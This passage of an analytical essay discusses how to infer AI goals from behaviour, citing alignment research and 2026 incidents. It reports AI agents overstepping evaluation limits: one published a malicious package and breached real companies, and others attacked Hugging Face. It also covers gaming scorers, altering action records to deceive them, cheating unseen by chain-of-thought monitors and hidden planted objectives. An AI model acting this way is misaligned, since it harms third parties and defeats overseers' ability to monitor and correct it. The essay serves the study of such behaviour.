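| What he wants (R) | How he chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| 1 for the pawn moves, 0 for anything else | He takes the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for the pawn moves, 0 for anything else | He takes the action with the lowest reward |
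| 0 for everything | He moves the pawn whatever the rewards are |
| 1 for taking the queen or giving checkmate, 0 for the pawn moves | He takes the best action he notices, and notices only pawn moves |

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because we can always suppose that the agent's planner ignores the rewards, as in the third row.

Choosing the simplest explanation would favor the first three rows over a realistic account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. By this measure, the first three rows are very simple because they need little more than a list of the moves. A realistic account is less simple because it has to include many separate biases.

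Every realistic account also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so an agent that wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way behaves exactly the same. The opposite account takes only two extra minus signs to write down, so simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it. Program length depends on the programming language, much as the length of Bennett's rules depends on the vocabulary, so Armstrong and Mindermann make their claim only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has successfully defined.

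The theorem matters when the father's abilities change. Someone who knows his whole policy can predict every move he makes now, but predicting how he will play after chess lessons requires knowing why he plays as he does. He will start to beat his daughter if he wants to win, and will make his losses look more genuine if he doesn't. Developers face the same uncertainty when they make a model more capable without knowing what it was trying to do before.

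### What an assumption about rationality adds

To choose between the pairs, an observer must make assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. Such an agent usually takes good actions and sometimes takes bad ones.

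Suppose the father chooses each time between the strong move and the pawn move. If he wants to win, the strong move has a value of 1 and the pawn move a value of 0, and he moves the pawn with a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. The probability that he does so both times is 0.07. If he wants to lose, the values are swapped, and the probability of two pawn moves is 0.53. The observer therefore favours "wants to lose" by more than seven to one.

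That answer is wrong if the father is a beginner who reliably overlooks strong moves. Noisy rationality allows only for occasional slips, but people's mistakes are often habits. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people nevertheless tend to agree about when someone is irrational, so they must share some assumptions. Bennett's rule for ascribing intent includes such an assumption, because it has observers use their own preferences. These assumptions work well enough between people but may not suit a machine.

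Knowing how an agent was made can clear up some of what its behavior leaves uncertain about its goals. Nobody seriously thinks AlphaZero was trying to lose, because its developers rewarded it for winning. But language models are trained with many kinds of reward, and we can't directly infer from any of them what goal, if any, the model has.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues ask whether language models merely repeat opinions or have coherent values that influence their decisions. They had models choose between pairs of described outcomes, hundreds in all, and looked for a single scale that would account for the choices. In their formula, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

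P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ turns a difference into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, suppose a model chooses a malaria cure over a new park 84 per cent of the time, and the park over a free pen 84 per cent of the time. If the square root is 1 for every pair, each of these gaps in utility is 1. The gap between the cure and the pen must then be 2, so the formula predicts that the model will choose the cure over the pen 98 per cent of the time. A single scale fits all three choices if the model does this, but not if it picks the pen half the time.

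More capable models fitted the formula better. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and the value they gave a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the possible prizes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and that developers may have to change those values as well as the models' visible behaviour.

One problem with the method is that it forces a model to choose even when it might have no preference. In one widely reported finding, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated a comparison of this kind but let models answer neutrally, and much of the apparent favouritism disappeared. The formula also assumes a version of noisy rationality, in which the model tries to choose the better outcome but sometimes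 makes mistakes. The utilities can't be evidence for that assumption, because calculating them depends on it.

A utility function can summarise a model's choices without showing what produces them. If we asked a model to answer as Ebenezer Scrooge, its choices between money and charity would probably fit a utility function very well, but that function would describe Scrooge's preferences. Similarly, if a model predicted what a sensible, helpful assistant would choose, its answers would become more coherent as its predictions improved. The coherence reported in *Utility Engineering* is evidence that a model's choices are not random, but it doesn't show whether the model has goals that it would pursue outside a questionnaire.

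### A character or an alien actor

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that something like the Scrooge example happens whenever anyone talks to a chatbot. A network that predicts text has to predict what people and fictional characters will do, so it learns to simulate many of them. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is mostly what users interact with. If so, the Assistant's goals should be roughly the kind humans have, because the network builds it from the same materials as its other characters.

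Their best evidence comes from surprising effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it began to express desires to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made the Assistant more like such a person. This didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice.

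Models also describe themselves as human for no obvious reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and contrast it with a picture known as the masked shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network itself is an agent that plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own. At the opposite extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims at all. The first two pictures lead to different expectations:

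| Question | The Assistant is a character with human-like goals | An alien agent plays the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What does training on one odd habit do? | The model acquires other traits of people with that habit | It may change the performance and leave the agent's goals alone |
| What happens when the model plays somebody else? | Its goals change with the character | Some goals stay the same under every character |
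| What does the model do with an opportunity that no human character would care about? | Nothing in particular | It may take the opportunity |

The results on insecure code fit the persona account well, but they don't exclude an alien actor, which would also play a villain if given a villain's lines. Almost any behaviour is compatible with hidden goals if the agent has reasons to conceal them. What we know about training favours the persona account for now, because predicting text rewards accurate simulation and gives no obvious advantage to a separate agent with its own plans. Later training on long tasks, which rewards a model for results, might give such an agent an advantage.

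A model's own statements about secret goals are poor evidence that an alien actor with hidden goals is producing its answers. Marks and colleagues started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words to the effect that it must not reveal its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, and nothing in the model's training would plausibly have rewarded it. The model seems to have completed the sentence as a fictional AI would.

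### Yudkowsky and Soares on strange goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have long warned about the dangers of AI, expect the goals of future systems to be much stranger than the persona account suggests. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write a model's goals. Training changes its parameters until its behaviour scores well.
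2. Many different goals would lead to the same high scores during training.
3. These goals lead to different behaviour once a system has options that it didn't have in training.
4. A system much more capable than people will have many such options, so it will probably pursue something that nobody intended or predicted.

They compare training with evolution. Our ancestors did better if they liked sweet food, because sweetness was a sign of energy. Today people buy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no usable energy. Someone who knew only that evolution selects for survival and reproduction would hardly have predicted this.

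The second step is well founded, and resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that one behaviour fits many reward functions. The conclusion depends more on how likely each possible goal is. The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a 2025 review of the book that developers have advantages over evolution, since they can test a system in many unusual situations and correct the problems they find. On the persona account, training on human text also makes human-like goals more likely than they would be if a goal were picked at random from all those that fit the model's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a model can predict people without wanting what they want, and that testing may miss the situations that matter most.

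Even if the argument from evolution is right, a goal that nobody could have predicted may still be easy to understand. An alien biologist might be amazed that people make calorie-free sweeteners, but would understand why once told that people enjoy sweet tastes. The argument is a reason to expect surprising goals, but it would support Bennett's worst case only with a further argument that those goals depend on distinctions we can't grasp.

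### How far to trust written reasoning

Current models often write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before an answer or action. Unlike the chess moves, it seems to state what the agent believes and wants. Its value depends on whether people can follow it and whether it is faithful, meaning that it mentions the considerations that actually led to the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek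 R1 39 per cent. The models could use these hints without much reasoning, so the figures may be lower than they would be on problems that require many written steps.

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. A second model that read the chain of thought caught about 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60 per cent. But when the researchers penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

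Words in a chain of thought can also lose their usual meanings. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports passages in which OpenAI's o3 used "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" with meanings that readers could only partly work out. The surrounding sentences often gave a rough idea of the meaning, so these uses look more like private shorthand than evidence of concepts people lack, but they do make the reasoning harder to check.

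### What Claude wrote about the internet

A readable chain of thought can mislead people too, as Anthropic found when it tried to explain why its models had attacked real companies. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text called the "flag". According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

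Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found a document in the exercise indicating that users at the fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for such packages. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It then found a free email provider and published the package, which ran on 15 computers outside the exercise. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.

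Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and "NOT okay". It then wrote that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and it never seriously reconsidered the question. When security scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors.

Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

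In July 2026, Anthropic said the incidents happened mainly because the models misunderstood their situation. It said they had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise and that none had pursued a goal of its own. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which also covered a newly discovered fourth incident. The company now regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

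Mythos 5's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as the father's chess. The model may have cared about harm but been wrong about where it was, or it may have recognised the danger well enough but cared too little. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic's researchers went back to points in the transcript, changed what the model saw there, and let it continue.

| What the researchers added | What happened |
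|---|---|
| Realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificates, just before the model committed to its plan | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent of cases instead of about 11, but took actions outside the exercise about as often as before (45 per cent) |
| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | The model never continued by its original route, though in 22 per cent of cases it looked for a simulated way to publish the package |
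| A reminder that only the named systems were in scope, as the latest message | The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of cases |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40 per cent of cases |

If Mythos 5 had been mistaken, it should have held back in the tests with realistic details as soon as it began to write that the target might be real. If it had been indifferent to harm, being told outright that the target was real should have made no difference. The results suggest an explanation between these two, in which the possibility of harm had little influence on the model's actions until the evidence was conclusive. The effect of the reminders also shows how strongly the model's recent activity influenced what it did next, and that influence isn't clearly a "belief" or a "goal".

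Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning. Some of the gap might have been reasonable, though, because the model had read a prompt saying that there was no internet access and the copies had not.

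The model's account of what it believed varied with the circumstances. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers normally, and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time. In one case, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent after being asked this.

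The chain of thought also misled a monitoring system, which would have missed the incident because it relied on the written claim that the environment was simulated. The problem was reasoning that favored a convenient conclusion, in words a person would have understood easily.

These experiments have weaknesses. Language models graded most of the answers, and the altered transcripts came from runs in which the model was already misbehaving. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though it has agreed to an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

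Mythos 5's aim was still easy to recognise: it was trying to capture the flag, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond that. Axios interpreted the incidents the same way in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It took weeks to establish how much the model's stated belief had to do with its actions, but the answer can be described in ordinary words, as rationalisation and recklessness. An alien agent might also have behaved this way, but the behaviour can be explained without one.

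In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its task impossible by accidentally disabling the target. It tried eight times to abandon the task before it attacked an outside system, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. These attempts suggest that the model continued partly because it had no way to quit. Someone who saw only the attack might instead infer that it was determined to win at any cost.

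### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

A model's goal can also be easy to misread from its actions, as in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to capture a flag by using a particular security flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, although the attack at first looked like an attempt to steal the answers.

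Their explanation has several steps:

1. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, so these agents looked for ways to cheat.
2. They found a way to communicate, and within hours had worked out how to generate a valid flag for any task.
3. They thought, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way.
4. They therefore wanted to deceive the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

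The investigators rely heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic. In this case, however, the agents' actions support their stated reasons. Agents that could already generate every flag had little use for a list of answers. They also spent much of their effort altering the records of their actions, which makes sense only if they expected something to read those records.

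Some of the agents' behaviour would be irrational if each cared only about its own score. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, such as disabling their target to see whether an easier version would replace it. But the recruiting agents looked for volunteers who had little time left, or who had already seen an illegitimate flag and thought they were bound to fail. Such agents had little to lose, so even a mild inclination to help others could explain their choice. Wijk and colleagues found such an inclination, along with signs that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

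The records could look strange even when their content was ordinary. In one message, an agent asked another to share details of its research, but the text is a long string of capitals and underscores, with names and code numbers run together, that a reader could easily take for noise. Agents also pressured each other, divided up work and argued about shared equipment. This behavior fits the persona account at least as well as it fits the idea of an alien mind.

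So the agents' goal was understandable, but people could establish it only with unusual access. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Running the models would let outsiders alter the evidence and observe the result, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, instead of relying on what the agents wrote.

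### A blind search for a planted objective

Nobody knew the right answer beforehand in any of these incidents, so we can't calculate how often investigators identify a goal correctly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a known answer. The model in the test, like the one trained on invented documents about an Oxford study, exploited supposed flaws in reward models and hid that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it, because its training documents described such recipes as getting higher ratings. It also exploited other flaws that its later training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

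Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, knowing only that it had some worrying objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal states and its training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed.

With only four teams, the success rate is very uncertain, and the teams that succeeded had more than one advantage. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect the difference. A recipe with too much chocolate could come from a taste for chocolate, a poor understanding of cooking, or an attempt to satisfy a rating system. Investigators can use training data to distinguish these explanations when the conversations aren't enough.

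The test was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the researchers wrote the objective down in English before they trained the model. The teams knew a description existed and only had to find it. Researchers could not use this design to plant a goal that people have no words for, so even a perfect score would not show whether investigators could recognise such a goal.
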